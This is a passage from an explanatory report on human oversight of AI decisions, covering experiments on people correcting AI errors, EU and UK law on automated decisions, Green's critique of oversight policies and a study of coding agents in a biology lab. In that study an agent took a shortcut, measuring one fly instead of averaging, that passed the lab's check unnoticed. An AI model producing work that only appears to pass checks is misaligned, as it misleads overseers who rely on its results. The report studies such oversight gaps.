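Jain and his colleagues also tried giving people help from the AI. In the fact-checking study, the content of that help made a large difference. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but were better at judging when to trust it if they saw only the search results and evidence it had found.

Xu and colleagues instead showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 hard questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's score. But most of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

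In the larger study, help of this kind made people worse at correcting the AI. Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order and hid its confidence, hoping they would notice when its top answer was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In a test of lie detection, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time.

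That lost independence also limits what any later rule can achieve. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions. Unaided people could correct 36.7% of those errors, or 12.7% of all questions. With the AI's help, they could correct only 20.6% of the errors, or about 7% of all questions. A perfect rule's score therefore falls from 78% to about 72%.

Another kind of help splits a question into smaller ones and asks people mainly about those where the AI is unsure. This resembles the division of labour that looks promising in the pooled results, but it depends on the question being split sensibly. In the study by Xu and colleagues, it seemed to help with long texts and with facts that people could look up, but on deception people got none of the 17 questions right. When the task was to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini split it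 into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked about the assistant. The results for particular subjects also rest on very few questions. An 18-point gain on one difficult test was two questions out of eleven.

Shi and colleagues told the AI, Gemini, to explain how each smaller question related to the overall goal. People's accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on questions Gemini got wrong it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The drop may be partly because people had little left to do. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

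The losses included errors that matter for safety. When people checked detailed plans by an AI agent, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones unaided, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions. They got better at recognising safe plans, so a measure that counted both kinds of mistake equally could have rated the help a success even though more unsafe plans got through.

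Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't isolate the effect of the help. Each method also used a different AI, so the results can't show which method is better. Experts might do better than members of the public, especially on scientific questions.

An organisation that wants people to catch an AI's mistakes could try showing them the AI's evidence but withholding its verdict until they have answered. But Jain and colleagues tested evidence without a verdict only on fact-checking, and the doctors in the heart-sounds experiment were no more accurate when they answered first.

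## Laws that require a human decision

The law may prevent an organisation from letting AI alone make decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application, even if the AI is more accurate than the organisation's staff.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision, according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. *Explaining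 automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a lender could pay someone to click "approve" on everything the software recommends. EU guidance quoted by the ICO is meant to close it. When people ask for human intervention, the reviewer must have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

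A lender could also get its decisions from another company. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA could say it only supplied a number, and the lender could say its own staff had decided. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice set no percentage, so it is unclear how often a lender's staff would have to depart from the score to escape the ruling.

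### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 in the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

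The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A British employer can now generally let software reject job applicants, but must tell them about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

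Human review therefore has two roles, which LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) sets out for public bodies. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is one of the safeguards if the decision is. Some employers may not know whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers and concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

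The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it lets ministers specify which cases count. Guidance from 2019 suggests that the regulator, the ICO, expects reviewers to play an active part and have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

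If an AI gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time and overrule the other 50 decisions. An employer that told reviewers to overrule 10% of decisions, so that the review looked independent, would force them to change at least 50 correct decisions.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision. This apparently holds even if the person never looks at the decision.

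### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biological features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

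The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but doesn't itself require evidence that they catch its errors. The doctors who failed to notice a faulty AI in the heart-sounds experiment could reject its answers throughout. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn users not to trust its system too much, but their employer decides how many cases they must get through in a day.

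None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies |
| UK test of meaningful human involvement | Applies since 5 February 2026 |
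| AI Act oversight duties, for listed uses such as hiring | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act oversight duties, for AI in products with their own EU safety rules | Start on 2 August 2028 |

Older systems get more time. For example, if a hiring tool goes on the market in November 2027, the duties will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Employers already have a related duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the 2026 amendment they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

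In Britain, the ICO consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that laws like these can do harm. The argument has four steps:

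1. Oversight policies assume that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.
2. Most evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. They often reject good advice and accept bad advice, and neither training nor explanations solve the problem.
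3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt, without making them safe.
4. They also shift the blame for mistakes from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the worker who was supposed to oversee it.

The second step has good support. For example, most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they could overrule. But the step describes only what usually happens, and the vending-machine workers did make useful overrides once the company limited how many they could make. Green accepts that better designs may help, so the evidence is a stronger reason to test oversight than to give up on it.

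Green's main example for the third step is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, and that if it does change them, it needs to be good enough to do so. The court accepted a questionable tool because a person had the last word. This one case can't show how often that happens, or how many tools governments would have rejected if they couldn't promise human oversight.

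Green would require agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable before they adopt it, and to provide evidence that any planned oversight works. They would have to test the arrangement on members of the public, then on the officials who would use it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

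The algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make most or all of the decisions that need little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In the remaining cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it improves their decisions.

One objection to this default is that it requires evidence about the algorithm but not about people working alone, who may be making serious mistakes while the agency gathers that evidence. A fairer rule would also require the agency to measure how well people do alone.

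### The moral crumple zone

The fourth step in Green's argument draws on the "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, instead of the system and the organisation behind it.

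Green describes what happened after Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green acknowledges that the detectives could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system.

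Other overseers have even less control. For example, a benefits officer who had to approve 300 AI decisions in a seven-hour day would have 84 seconds for each, and might see only the AI's summary. If 2% of the decisions were wrong, the officer would approve about six wrong ones a day unless the summaries revealed the errors. The office could then truthfully tell an inquiry that a trained official had approved every decision.

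### Reasons for discretion other than accuracy

People may want a human decision even when the AI makes fewer mistakes. For example, the rules might let an official stop benefits for a claimant who missed two appointments while sitting with a sick child in hospital. The official may have every fact right and still have to decide what would be fair. Green notes that public policies often have vague or conflicting goals, and that discretion lets officials balance them in light of a person's circumstances. Discretion also lets officials treat similar people differently for bad reasons, which is why governments wanted consistent algorithms.

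A human decision-maker can also be required to give reasons for the decision and take responsibility for it. The claimant can contest the decision before a person who can change it.

The benefits officer with 84 seconds per case provides almost none of this. The officer hasn't seen the letter from the hospital and can't give reasons beyond those in the AI's summary. If the claimant appeals and another officer spends 84 seconds reading the same summary, nobody has considered the objection. The officer's signature may even make the decision harder to contest, because the British safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. A claimant might first have to show that the officer's involvement was not meaningful.

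An agency could provide some of these benefits without having a person make every decision. Its director could answer publicly for the system, and trained staff could reconsider any decision that someone contests. Green objects that relying on later review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know how to request a review or can't afford to.

Individual attention is harder to provide after a decision, because someone has to read the hospital letter before the payments stop. Green argued in 2022 that algorithms follow fixed rules and can't adapt to unusual circumstances. That describes a points-based risk score better than a current language model, which can read the letter and take it into account. The practical case for human attention is therefore weaker than it was. People who think choices about fairness should be made by someone who can answer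 for them will still want an official to decide, but the official needs enough time to do so.

### Overseeing agents in a biology lab

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines what it takes to oversee AI agents. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology lab where researchers test coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary scientific tasks.

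In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures. That fly happened to be typical, so the result was close enough to pass the lab's check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

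Some invented speeds show how this can happen. If four flies average 8, 10, 10 and 12 millimetres per second, the group average is 10, and an agent that measures only the second fly also gets 10. If the flies average 8, 10, 15 and 19, the group average is 13, but the agent still gets 10. An automatic test with more varied flies could have caught the mistake, but somebody would still have needed to know that scientists in this field average each fly separately.

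Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to know what the agent can and can't do, see clearly what it is doing, have control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, developers tended to emphasise intervention, such as pause buttons and requests for approval, and neglect the knowledge and observation that overseers need to tell when to intervene.

More information doesn't necessarily help. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, and many people could answer the question themselves in that time.

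They recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and show the warning signs that matter for the task instead of everything the agent does. Before anything goes wrong, employers should secure access to the agent's records and the right to an independent review. Employers should also decide who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or order it to repeat the work, and give those people the time and training to do so.

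These proposals are sensible, but the study didn't test whether they help people catch more errors. The lab's researchers also examined the agents' work after it was finished, so the case studies provide more evidence about checking results than about supervising an agent as it works.

### A test of meaningful involvement

An organisation can check whether a person's involvement is meaningful by asking five questions. The questions draw on legal rules, official guidance and research, but no law sets them out as a single test. The AI Act requirements in the table start in 2027 or later.

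| | Question | From law and official guidance | From research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer change the result without being punished for it? | The AI Act requires authority and the ability to override. ICO guidance adds protection from penalties. | Passi and Singh recommend naming who can stop an agent or order a rerun. |
| Information | Can the reviewer see the evidence, and not just the AI's answer? | The AI Act requires that overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output. | Overrides work best when people know something relevant that the AI doesn't. |
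| Time | Can the reviewer examine the case before the decision takes effect? | The AI Act requires "necessary support" but sets no minimum time. | Passi and Singh recommend setting time aside for oversight. |
| Skill | Can the reviewer judge cases without the AI, and notice when it is wrong? | The AI Act requires competence and training. | Tests should include cases in which the AI gives a wrong answer. |
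| Record of changed outcomes | Does the organisation know which results the reviewer changed, and whether the changes were right? | The AI Act requires organisations to keep the system's logs for at least six months. ICO guidance warns about routine agreement without evidence of a real assessment. | A count of overrides doesn't show whether they helped. Green also recommends checking them for racial disparities. |

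If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, the reviewer's role is probably nominal. The record shows whether a reviewer who can change results improves them.

If the record is too short to show this, the organisation can give the reviewer 100 old cases with known answers, half of which the AI got wrong. A reviewer who corrects 45 of the wrong answers and keeps 48 of the right ones is using judgement. One who corrects only five of the wrong answers is mostly just approving what the AI decided, and one who changes nearly all 100 isn't telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones.
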